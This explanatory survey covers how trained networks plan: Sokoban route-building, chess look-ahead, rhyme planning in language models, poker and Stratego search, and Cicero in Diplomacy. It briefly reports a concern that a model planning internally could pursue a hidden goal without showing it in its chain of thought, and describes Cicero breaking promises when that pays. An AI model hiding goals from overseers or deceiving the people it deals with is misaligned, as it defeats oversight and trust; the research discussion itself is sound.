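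The researchers suspected that the network stores, for each square, the direction in which a box will next leave it. To check, they trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that uses weighted sums of the 32 numbers a layer holds for one square to pick one of five answers (up, down, left, right or never). The probe has only 160 adjustable parameters, so it can hardly work out a route by itself, and similar probes given the picture instead of the network's memory did much worse. Across the whole board, the probe's answers usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. When the network stood still for five steps, these routes became more accurate as it computed.

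A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Bush and colleagues therefore built levels with a short and a long route, and altered the network's memory by adding the probe's pattern for "never" along the short route and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. With this change in the last layer, the network pushed the box along the long route in 80.6 per cent of cases. With random patterns of similar strength, it did so in 4.1 per cent. In similar levels with two walking routes for the worker, the figures were 98.8 and 27.8 per cent.

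### The algorithm inside

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found they could read the plan without a probe. Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square, and a *channel* is one of these numbers taken across all squares. In a channel for pushing boxes right, a high value on a square means a box there will go right. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold parts of routes. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent.

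Suppose a box has to move two squares down and two squares right. The network builds the route roughly as follows:

1. It marks possible pushes next to the box and next to the target.
2. It extends these marks one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. It favours straight lines and turns mainly when it cannot continue straight on.
3. At walls and other obstacles it produces negative values. These spread back along the route and erase its last part, so another route can take over.
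4. If down-then-right and right-then-down both work, the two directions inhibit each other at the box's square until the stronger one wins.

When the researchers removed the connections through which the directions inhibit each other, both routes stayed active. The procedure resembles bidirectional search, a standard method that searches from the start and the goal at once, except that the network extends many routes in parallel. This requires information about where each push takes a box, which the weights that extend the routes contain. The network has therefore learned part of a world model without being explicitly trained to do so.

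The network prefers short routes, apparently because a shorter route tends to connect the box and the target sooner, not because the network adds up the routes' costs. Taufeeque and colleagues used their understanding of the mechanism to make the network solve a 40 × 40 level, which has sixteen times the area of its training levels. They did this by multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4. They found the same main components in four other networks they had trained separately, but could not interpret 21 of the original network's channels.

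They regard the network as a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. Safety researchers proposed the idea in 2019, when no examples existed, and worried that the learned goal might differ from the training goal. In this network the two goals do differ, but harmlessly. Training penalises every extra step, but the values in the route channels do not measure a route's length.

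### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied its policy network without the tree search. They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a smaller version did not.

In one position, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The knight move makes sense only to a player who has seen the rook move. Leela's network keeps separate internal values for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could replace the values for one square with those from a slightly altered position. Doing this in a middle layer for the destination of the player's second move (h4 in the example) reduced the probability of the correct choice by an amount equivalent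 to a fall from 50 to 13 per cent. Excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move, the most influential other square had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to 37 per cent. A probe could also identify the player's second move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random weights.

Jenner and colleagues note that they tested only one line of play in each position, so they do not know whether the network searches by comparing several lines or only looks ahead along one.

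Correct look-ahead does not always determine the network's move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the network's preferred move after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the solution but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead mechanism worked normally in these puzzles. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of them, and the late layers tend to favour safe moves. When the researchers weakened the network's response to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

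Tree search would have corrected most of these errors. In 97 per cent of the puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose, so a program that compared the two would have picked the right move. With its normal search, Leela solves these puzzles if it has enough time.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Language models such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku write one word or part of a word at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that when Haiku writes a poem, it sometimes chooses a rhyme before starting a line instead of looking for one only at the end. Given a line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote one that ended in "a starving rabbit". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the first word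 of the new line.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a line that led up to "habit" instead. In a sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the new line ended in the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

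Later studies of open models found less planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if an internal representation causes it to write a later word and also shapes the words that come before that word. For example, a model can correctly write "an" after "Someone who handles financial records is" if it already represents "accountant". The Qwen-3 model with 14 billion parameters got more than 80 per cent of such "an" cases right, while the two smallest models always wrote "a".

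Rhyming was harder, and the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60 per cent of its couplets. Altering the rhyme features at the end of the first line often changed the final word of the second, but it did not make the words before it fit the new rhyme any better. The model mostly seems to start the second line without having selected a rhyme, and to select one only near the end.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested models from three families and found that probes could read the upcoming rhyme at the line break in all three. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. The others kept using the rhyming word in the previous line, so a study based on probes alone would have overestimated how many of them plan.

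Planning can also vary from task to task within one model. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the small model Gemma-2-2B planned in some programming tasks and improvised in others, with no clear rule, and sometimes planned towards a wrong answer. All these open models are much smaller than today's leading models. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size, so larger models may well plan more.

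### Chess without search, and search in two places

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues trained a network that plays chess at grandmaster strength without tree search. It learned from the evaluations of Stockfish, which does search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes this as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network. The search therefore took place before the game instead of during it, except that Stockfish still broke ties when all the leading moves were almost certain to win.

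Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, compared two ways of adding search during play. Their 2.7-billion-parameter model has the architecture of a language model, but they trained it only on games in text form. It can track the board, list the legal moves and estimate the value of each.

In *external search*, a separate program runs Monte Carlo tree search and calls the model to get new positions and evaluations. In *internal search*, the model itself writes out a search tree as part of its answer and then chooses a move. It learned to do this from example trees that the researchers built with the help of Stockfish.

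| Player | Estimated chess rating |
|---|---|
| Model of Schultz and colleagues, no search | 2,923 |
| Network of Ruoss and colleagues | 2,926 |
| External search, 100 simulations per move | 2,988 |
| External search, 500 simulations | 3,131 |
| External search, 2,000 simulations | 3,209 |
| Stockfish at its highest level, 2 seconds per move | 3,474 |

Searching with 2,000 simulations raises the model's rating by 286 points, enough to score about 84 per cent against the same model without search. The ratings are estimates from a tournament between programs and are tied to a scale for fast games, which the searching versions would be too slow to play.

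Schultz and colleagues found that, with internal search, the model's rating rises with the length of its written answer as the search tree grows, up to a depth of two moves and a breadth of four. In one position, the model first preferred a move to d6, then found the only winning move, a capture on g6, by writing out the lines one step further. These results are not directly comparable with those in the table, because the researchers stopped the games once one side had a decisive advantage. The model sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in won positions.

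### Is a separate planner unnecessary?

The Sokoban network is strong evidence that ordinary training can produce planning without a separate search program. The network forms routes, drops bad ones and acts on the rest. Taufeeque and colleagues found this mechanism in every network they checked. DRC networks also rival MuZero at Sokoban.

But the designers built in a memory shaped like the board and several rounds of computation per move, which suit an algorithm that spreads routes from square to square. When Guez and colleagues replaced this memory with one without a spatial layout, the network solved only 74 per cent of the ordinary levels. On the hardest levels, their larger DRC network solved 80 per cent in less than 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small DRC network solved 94 per cent in ten hours.

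The learned algorithm is also specific to Sokoban. The network's weights encode how boxes move on a grid and would not help with planning a delivery schedule. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found separate mechanisms for different tasks in language models, rather than one general planner.

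Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pre-training puts little pressure on a language model to plan. During pre-training, the model always continues from the correct text, even if its own last choice would have led to a dead end, so it is never penalized for failing to plan ahead. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own earlier choices, which may create more pressure to plan. They also raise the safety concern that a model that planned internally could pursue a hidden goal without revealing it in its chain of thought, though they saw little complex planning in the models they studied.

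Changing a game's rules would be a good test of how general such planning is. If Sokoban allowed boxes to be pulled as well as pushed, a classical planner would need only an extra action in its domain file. A network with a general planning ability should use the new rule as soon as it receives it, while one with a specialised mechanism would need retraining. The Sokoban network has no way to receive a rule, so the test requires a language model or a network trained on many games. Researchers could also disable the components that a model uses to plan in one task and see whether its planning in unrelated tasks gets worse.

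External search was still improving the chess model's play at 2,000 simulations per move. If a network's internal planning were equally deep, its results should keep improving over a similar range of extra computing time, but the published gain for the Sokoban network comes from at most ten additional steps.

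## Planning with hidden information in poker and Stratego

AlphaZero can give every position a value because both players see the whole board. In poker, the value of a bet depends on what the opponent believes about the player's cards, and those beliefs depend on how the player would have bet with other cards. Strong poker programs therefore combine search with game theory. More recent programs for the board game Stratego and the online game Generals.io get most or all of their strength from training, which raises the question of how much search is still needed.

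### Why ordinary tree search fails

Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built two leading poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University, use rock-paper-scissors to show that a position in a game with hidden information may have no fixed value. Suppose one player chooses in secret before the other chooses. A program playing first looks one move ahead and needs a value for each position it could reach. At equilibrium, the second player picks each option a third of the time, so all three positions are worth 0. By these values, always playing rock is as good as any other strategy, so the program might do that. An opponent who notices will always play paper and win every game. The value of the position after rock therefore depends on how often the program plays rock.

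An *information set* is a group of situations that a player cannot tell apart. In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards. When a player holds two kings and faces a bet, the information set covers every pair of cards the opponent might have. The player must act the same way in all of those situations, and the opponent, who cannot see the kings, is under the same constraint.

A simple game shows why bluffing is profitable. Suppose there is $2 in the pot and the first player is equally likely to have a winning or a losing hand. Only the first player knows which. They can bet $2 or check, and checking gives the pot to the better hand. If they bet, the second player can fold or pay $2 to call.

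If the first player bets only with winning hands, the opponent will always fold, so the first player collects $2 half the time, or $1 on average. If the first player bets with every hand, the opponent will always call, so the first player gains $4 with a winning hand and loses $2 with a losing one, which is again $1 on average. But a first player who bets with every winning hand and half of the losing ones averages $1.50 whatever the opponent does. If the opponent always folds, the first player collects $2 in three quarters of the hands. If the opponent always calls, the first player gains $4 in half of the hands and loses $2 in a quarter of them.

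The *exploitability* of a strategy is how much less it earns against its most damaging opponent than an equilibrium strategy would earn against its own. An equilibrium strategy earns the first player $1.50 in that case, while never bluffing and always bluffing each earn $1.00, so both have an exploitability of $0.50.

### Regret matching

A program can find the right balance by playing against itself and recording its regrets. An action's regret is the total amount by which it would have done better than the program's actual play. Regret matching chooses each action with a probability proportional to its regret, counting negative regrets as zero. If no regret is positive, all actions are equally likely.

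In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The program plays rock and loses to paper. The regret for rock is 0. Paper would have drawn, so the regret for paper is 1, and scissors would have won, so the regret for scissors is 2. In the next game, the program therefore plays rock with probability 0, paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. Suppose it picks scissors and loses to rock. This adds 1 to the regret for rock and 2 to the regret for paper. The totals for rock, paper and scissors are now 1, 3 and 2, so the next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

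If $R_t(a)$ is the total regret for action $a$ after $t$ games, the rule is

$$\pi_{t+1}(a) = \frac{\max(R_t(a),\,0)}{\sum_b \max(R_t(b),\,0)}$$

When two players both use regret matching, their current strategies can cycle, but in a zero-sum game their average strategies approach an equilibrium. This is because regret matching drives each player's average regret per game towards zero, however the other plays. Suppose both average regrets have fallen to at most $\epsilon$ and the first player has scored an average of $u$ per game, so the second has averaged $-u$.

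No single action would have earned the first player more than $u + \epsilon$ per game against the opponent's past play. Facing all of that past play gives the same average result as facing the opponent's average strategy, so the first player cannot earn more than $u + \epsilon$ against that strategy. Similarly, the second player can earn at most $-u + \epsilon$ against the first player's average strategy. The two limits add up to $2\epsilon$, so neither player can gain more than $2\epsilon$ by abandoning the average strategies. The argument fails when a game is not zero-sum, because the two scores need not cancel.

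### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) extends regret matching to games with many decisions by running it separately at every information set. The program controls both sides, so it can calculate what each action would have earned against the other side's current strategy. It weights the result by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead to that information set if the player were trying to reach it. This counterfactual weighting prevents the program from neglecting a decision just because its own current strategy avoids it.

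In the betting example, both players start by choosing at random, so half of all bets are bluffs and calling is profitable. In the second round, the opponent calls every time, so bluffs lose money and the first player stops bluffing. Calling then becomes unprofitable, so the opponent starts to fold, and after some further rounds bluffing is profitable again. The strategies keep changing, but on average the first player bluffs with half of the losing hands and the opponent calls half of the bets.

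*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) explains that after $T$ rounds, the distance from equilibrium is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Halving this bound therefore takes four times as many rounds. In practice, a variant called CFR+ is often much faster. It resets negative totals to zero after every round, so the program can quickly return to an action that did badly early on. Researchers used CFR+ to compute nearly perfect play for two-player limit hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes and about 10^13 decision points. The no-limit version has 10^161, too many for a program to visit even once.

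### Solving the rest of a hand safely

Libratus, the first program to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em, starts from a simplified version of the game. Brown and Sandholm (2017) removed most bet sizes, so that a bet of $101 might count as $100, and sorted the 2.4 billion card combinations of the last betting round into 1.25 million groups. Running CFR on this smaller game produced a *blueprint* strategy that is detailed for the first two of the four betting rounds but crude for the last two. In those last two rounds, Libratus computes a finer strategy during play through *subgame solving*, the poker equivalent of decision-time search.

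In chess, a program can analyse the current position without considering the rest of the game. The same approach can go badly wrong in poker. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates the problem with a coin game. Only the first player sees how a fair coin lands. That player can sell the coin or let the second player guess the result. Selling earns the first player $0.50 on average for heads and loses them $0.50 on average for tails. If the second player guesses, a wrong guess earns the first player $1 and a right guess costs them $1.

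The second player should guess heads 25 per cent of the time. The first player then averages $0.50 by letting the second player guess if the coin is heads and −$0.50 if it is tails, the same as from selling. If tails became the side that sold for a profit, the second player should guess heads 75 per cent of the time, even though the guessing works the same way and the first player has already turned down the option to sell.

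*Unsafe* subgame solving assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. Suppose that, in the blueprint, the first player lets the second player guess three quarters of the time when the coin lands heads and half the time when it lands tails. The coin is then heads in 60 per cent of the cases where the second player guesses, so unsafe solving has the second player always guess heads. A first player who expects this will sell the coin whenever it lands heads and let the second player guess only when it lands tails, for an average profit of $0.75 instead of 0.

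In *safe* subgame solving, the program calculates as if the opponent could choose, with each possible hand, between entering the subgame and taking the payoff that hand would earn against the blueprint. It then looks for a strategy that makes entering no more attractive than taking the payoff. The blueprint itself meets this condition, so such a strategy exists, and the new strategy should be no more exploitable than the blueprint.

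Libratus uses estimated payoffs, which weakens the guarantee slightly but makes its play less cautious. If every estimate is within $\Delta$ of the true value, the resulting strategy is at most $2\Delta$ more exploitable than the best one available for the subgame. Libratus also stops protecting against hands that a sensible opponent would have folded earlier, such as a two and a seven of different suits. When the opponent makes a bet that the simplified game left out, the program solves a new subgame that includes it.

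In tests on small poker games, safe solving cut exploitability to less than a quarter of the blueprint's. Unsafe solving did better in one game but made exploitability nearly ten times as high in another. Libratus nonetheless uses the unsafe method once per hand, when it first reaches the third betting round, because it often works well and needs less stored information.

### Libratus and Pluribus against professionals

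In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four specialists over 20 days. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, where a big blind is a compulsory bet that poker players use as a unit. All four professionals lost, and Carnegie Mellon University put Libratus's total winnings at more than $1.8 million in chips. Every night, Libratus computed responses to bet sizes that its opponents had used often and that the blueprint had handled only by rounding.

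Search during play made a large difference. Against Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program, the unmodified blueprint lost 0.8 ± 1.5 big blinds per 100 hands, while the version with subgame solving won 6.3 ± 2.8. However, Libratus could search only late in a hand, because it always calculated to the end, which took too much computation from earlier points. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) introduced a method that can stop before the end and needs much less computation.

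Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, uses a form of this method. At the point where its search stops, each remaining player can choose among four ways of continuing: the blueprint, or one of three versions of it that fold more, call more or raise more. A predictable strategy then scores poorly in the search because an opponent can switch to a continuation that punishes it. Pluribus also calculates what it would do with every hand it could hold and balances these choices against one another before acting on its actual cards.

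Computing the blueprint for Pluribus took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, which would have cost about $144 at 2019 cloud prices. During play, it ran on two processors, compared with 100 for Libratus, and took about 20 seconds per hand when playing itself.

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, by Brown and Sandholm, reports two experiments of 10,000 hands each. In one, a single copy of Pluribus played five professionals and won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands (standard error 2.5). In the other, five copies played one professional and Pluribus won 3.2 (standard error 1.5). These figures already include a correction that removes much of the luck. They support the conclusion that Pluribus was the stronger player, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

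The theory behind Libratus does not carry over to six players. CFR may not converge to an equilibrium, and an equilibrium strategy would not protect a player anyway. In Brown and Sandholm's example, players pick points on a ring and try to be as far from one another as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player independently calculates one and takes a place in it, the players will probably not be evenly spaced. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed for a program that beats strong humans in practice, rather than one that satisfies a game-theoretic definition. The program's success shows that the method can work without a guarantee, at least in poker.

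### One algorithm for open and hidden-information games

Schmid and colleagues designed Student of Games to use a single algorithm for both games like chess, which Libratus cannot play, and games like poker, which AlphaZero cannot play. Like AlphaZero, it trains a network by self-play and grows a search tree in promising directions, but it alternates between adding positions to the tree and running CFR on the current tree. The network receives the public information, such as the bets and the cards on the table, and the probability of each private hand. It returns a value for every hand each player might hold.

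In a game like chess, each player has only one possible "hand", so the same procedure applies. Schmid and colleagues prove that in two-player zero-sum games the search approaches an equilibrium as it runs longer, up to an error that depends on the network's accuracy. In a miniature poker game, small enough for them to calculate exploitability exactly, more training and more search each reduced exploitability.

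Student of Games beat Slumbot, the best openly available program for two-player no-limit hold'em, by 0.7 big blinds per 100 hands, with a margin of error of 0.3. It also played Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a player whose location they see only on certain rounds. It won 55 per cent of games against the best existing program, which ran 10 million simulations per search while Student of Games ran 400.

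The generality of Student of Games makes it weaker at games without hidden information. In Go, it won only 2 of 400 games against AlphaZero, although it ran twice as many simulations. Schmid and colleagues suspect that Monte Carlo tree search is more efficient than CFR when nothing is hidden. The algorithm also has to list every private situation consistent with the public information. This is manageable in Texas hold'em, where there are 1,326 possible hands, but impossible in Stratego, where the pieces have more than 10^33 possible arrangements.

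### Ataraxos and Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10 × 10 board and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's type stays hidden until it meets an enemy piece. Both players then reveal their pieces, and the weaker piece usually leaves the board. DeepMind's program DeepNash, published in 2022, learned the game by self-play and won 42 of 50 games on a website, but few top players used the site by then. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it.

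*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2026) presents Ataraxos, the first program to play Stratego at a superhuman level. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them. Both learn from self-play by *policy-gradient* training, which makes a network more likely to repeat choices that led to wins.

With hidden information, this kind of training can cycle, as players do in rock-paper-scissors when each keeps switching to beat the other's last choice. CFR deals with this by averaging, while Ataraxos limits how far each update can change the networks and penalizes play that is too predictable. The penalty and the updates both start large and shrink during training. When the researchers weakened the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first, then became predictable and learned little more.

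A third network is trained to predict the opponent's hidden pieces, using self-play games in which their identities are known. Before each move, Ataraxos uses this network to generate plausible arrangements of those pieces. It tries candidate moves on these arrangements, lets the move network play both sides for up to 40 moves, and averages the estimated values of the positions reached. It then shifts the move network's probabilities towards the better moves, much as one more step of training would, and picks a move at random according to the adjusted probabilities. In the match described below, Ataraxos used 1,000 simulated continuations and about 1.3 seconds per move on one graphics processor.

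The program never has to list all 10^33 arrangements, but it does assume that the opponent plays like its own network. Unsafe subgame solving makes a similar assumption, and the results show the same danger:

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2,095 |
| Search as used in the match | 2,218 |
| Search that assumes the opponent arranges and moves pieces at random | 2,148 |
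| Search with no penalty for departing from the move network | 1,733 |

The full search adds 123 rating points, enough to score about two thirds of the points against an opponent as strong as the network alone. Without the penalty, the program is much weaker with search than with no search. Sokota and colleagues explain that the program then exploits quirks of its own network that other opponents don't share.

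Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. The match lasted three weeks, and Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and use it repeatedly. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games.

Training Ataraxos took 16 graphics processors for a week and another 4 for four days, and cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at similar prices. DeepNash also needed about 5.5 billion games, compared with 163 million for Ataraxos, so better hardware and faster code explain only part of the saving.

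The researchers also tested the method on Barrage Stratego, which uses eight pieces per side. Without search, the network won 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players, including Niemeijer, ranked first, whom it beat by 26 wins to 21 with 3 draws. With search, it beat him by 31 to 14 with 5 draws, although he had already had 50 games to study its style. Fifty games are too few to measure precisely how much search helped.

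### A superhuman agent without search

Generals.io is a fast strategy game in which each player expands across a grid, builds an army and tries to capture the opponent's base, the "general". Players see only their own squares and the squares next to them, though a scoreboard shows both players' total land and troops. Both players move at the same time, every half second.

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for seven days on four graphics processors. It learned by policy-gradient self-play, without human games, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. The two bases started close together in early training because an inexperienced agent on a full-size map would almost never find the enemy's base.

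The agent does not search during play. At each turn, its network takes in the visible map, some records of earlier observations and the recent history of the scoreboard, and gives a probability for every move. This takes 32 milliseconds on a laptop without a graphics processor. The deployed network is a running average of the weights from roughly the last thousand rounds of training. From the 4,000th round on, averaged networks beat the latest network by a mean of about 65 Elo points. Straka and colleagues suggest that averaging preserves responses to styles of play that no longer appear in self-play. The method resembles the averaging in CFR but has no guarantee.

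The agent beat the two highest-rated human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18. The first score is overwhelming evidence, but the second is only moderately strong because it comes from just 50 games. The agent also came first in all ten weekly rankings during its two months on the public server. Part of its advantage may be speed, since people also have only half a second per turn.

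Its 13–0 record against a program called Human.exe is more relevant to planning, because the trained network that won has no hand-written planning routines. Human.exe has about thirty, for tasks such as gathering troops or intercepting an attack, and it keeps explicit estimates of where hidden armies might be.

The network may have learned to keep such estimates itself. Straka and colleagues found that one of its 56 attention heads, the parts that determine which areas of the map influence the result, tends to focus on the enemy base before the player has seen it. After first contact with the enemy, it focused most strongly on the correct 3 × 3 block of squares 32 per cent of the time and within one block of it 79 per cent of the time. Random guessing would achieve 1.6 and 12 per cent. The researchers did not alter this head to see whether the agent's moves depend on it.

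### When search is needed

Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent show that a network can play hidden-information games at a superhuman level without decision-time search. Search still helped Ataraxos, but far less than it helped AlphaGo Zero. The gains are not directly comparable, because chance plays a larger part in Stratego than in Go and keeps the ratings closer together. The search in Ataraxos is designed to imitate one training step, so Sokota and colleagues expect its benefit to level off however long it runs.

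Whether an agent needs search seems to depend more on the quality of its stored strategy than on whether information is hidden. Libratus needed search because its stored strategy, or blueprint, treated many different hands and bets as the same. A network can respond to details that such a blueprint leaves out, so search has less to correct. Straka and colleagues cite a recent comparison by Rudolph and colleagues, in which well-tuned policy-gradient methods matched or beat CFR-based methods on standard test games. The time available also matters. A Stratego player can spend a second or more on a move, but an agent that has to act every half second has little time to search, and Straka and colleagues did not need search to beat the best players.

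The case for search is stronger when an opponent can study the agent and look for weaknesses. Safe subgame solving limits how much any opponent can gain, a guarantee that a good record against people doesn't provide. A trained adversary beat KataGo despite its superhuman strength at Go. Niemeijer had 20 games to find a weakness and the top Generals.io player had 256, but neither found one that was enough to win. An adversary like KataGo's could play millions of games, which would be a much harder test of whether these agents can do without the guarantees that poker programs get from search.

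## Diplomacy and strategic play by language models

In the board game Diplomacy, unlike in poker or Stratego, players have reason to help their opponents. Seven players compete for control of Europe, and none can make much progress without allies. Their scores add up to a fixed total, so the game as a whole is zero-sum, but any two players can gain together at the expense of the other five.

As in six-player poker, playing an equilibrium strategy in Diplomacy does not guarantee a player any particular payoff. Different equilibria of Diplomacy can give the same player very different payoffs, whereas all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give a player the same expected payoff, called the *value* of the game.

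Diplomacy has seven players and a map with 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. Before each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, but their promises are not binding. Then all players reveal their orders at once. A unit can hold its position, move, or support another unit, including another player's. A player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders. If the game ends without a winner, the players share the points according to the supply centres they hold, so equally good players would average 14.3 per cent each.

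### Playing the wrong equilibrium

Suppose two allies each have a unit next to an enemy province. They capture it only if one attacks and the other supports the attack. Success is worth 1 to each of them:

| | Eastern ally: attack | Eastern ally: support |
|---|---|---|
| Western ally: attack | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Western ally: support | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Both ways of dividing the roles are equilibria. Suppose human players let the western ally attack 90 per cent of the time. A program trained against copies of itself may have settled on the opposite habit, which works every time with its copies. When it plays as the eastern ally with a human partner, it attacks, and the attack succeeds only 10 per cent of the time. A program that predicts the human habit and supports its partner's attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The two equilibria have identical payoffs, so a program can't work out from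 the table which one people use.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, found signs of this problem in the full game of "no-press" Diplomacy, in which players cannot send messages. Their program, DORA, learned entirely by self-play. On each turn, it used regret matching to approximate an equilibrium over a limited set of candidate actions. In a two-player version, it averaged 78 per cent against top human players over 26 games, after a correction for luck.

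In the seven-player game, one copy of DORA scored only 11 per cent against six copies of SearchBot, a program built on records of human games. One SearchBot scored even less against six DORAs, at 1.1 per cent, so DORA's low score was not simply due to weak play. Two versions of DORA trained from different random starting points also did badly when they played each other, scoring 7.5 and 3.2 per cent. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that each training run had probably reached a different equilibrium.

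Allies can coordinate by talking, since a message such as "I'll attack, you support" assigns the roles. But a program that learns to communicate only with copies of itself won't necessarily learn English, and in Diplomacy the sender may also be lying.

### How Cicero plans its moves

Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, plays the full game with messages. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how it combines a planner with a language model. The planner has to predict the other players, and imitating records of human games is not reliable enough, partly because an imitation model can learn accidental links between what people write and what they do. Cicero therefore uses a method called piKL, which assumes that players pursue their own interests but stay close to normal human behaviour. Player $i$ chooses a policy $\pi_i$ to maximise

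$$U_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the player's expected score when the others follow $\pi_{-i}$. The *anchor policy* $\tau_i$ gives the probability of each action according to a model trained on human games. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the player's policy departs from the anchor, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for departing from it. If $Q_i(a)$ is the expected score of action $a$ against the others' current policies, the best policy is

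$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a)\, e^{Q_i(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose an ally has promised support. The anchor gives a 90 per cent chance that the ally will keep the promise and a 10 per cent chance that it will attack. Keeping the promise is worth 0.20 to the ally and attacking is worth 0.30. With $\lambda = 1$, piKL predicts an 11 per cent chance of an attack, almost the same as the anchor. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the chance is 23 per cent, and with $\lambda = 0.01$ it is over 99.9 per cent.

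Since each player's best action depends on what the others do, piKL repeats this calculation for all of them and averages the results. The predictions approach an equilibrium of a modified game that penalizes departures from human habits. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) reports that, with $\lambda = 0.1$, piKL predicted human moves in no-press Diplomacy as accurately as imitation did and played much better.

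Cicero then chooses its own action $a_i$ by maximising $u_i(a_i,\pi_{-i}) + \lambda \log \tau_i(a_i)$, where $\lambda$ is only 0.003. If Cicero were the ally in the example, it would attack whenever attacking was worth at least 0.007 more than keeping the promise. Cicero therefore predicts fairly human behaviour from the other players but departs from it more readily in its own play.

### How plans and messages affect each other

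Cicero's language model has 2.7 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on internet text, then on 40,408 online Diplomacy games containing 12.9 million messages. To connect messages with moves, they labelled each training message with an *intent*, the actions that the sender and recipient would most likely take if the conversation stopped there. A separate model produced these labels after training on conversations in which the players seemed to be telling the truth about their orders.

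During play, the planner supplies the intent, which consists of an action for Cicero and an action for the recipient of the message. Cicero's action is the one it currently plans to take. For the recipient, the planner picks the likely action that is best for Cicero. If Cicero plans to enter Bulgaria with the recipient's support, the language model might write a request for that support. Experts judged 93 per cent of messages written this way consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 76 per cent for a version of the model that saw neither the intent nor the board.

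Messages also affect the plan, because the anchor policy depends on the conversation. In one example, Cicero, playing France, suggested to England that they stop fighting. When England agreed, Cicero estimated an 85 per cent chance that England would withdraw and moved its own fleet away. When England sent a hostile reply, Cicero estimated about a 90 per cent chance that England would attack and attacked first. When England asked it to give up two important positions in return for peace, the planner kept its armies on the coast because leaving would have exposed Cicero too much.

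Cicero uses piKL, rather than a separate lie detector, to account for possible lies. A promise makes the promised move more likely in the anchor policy, but piKL lowers that probability if the other player would gain by breaking the promise.

### Forty games against people

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. It scored 25.8 per cent on average, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4 per cent. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. Nobody told the players during these games that one of them was a program. After one game, a player said in a chat that they suspected one of Cicero's accounts was a bot.

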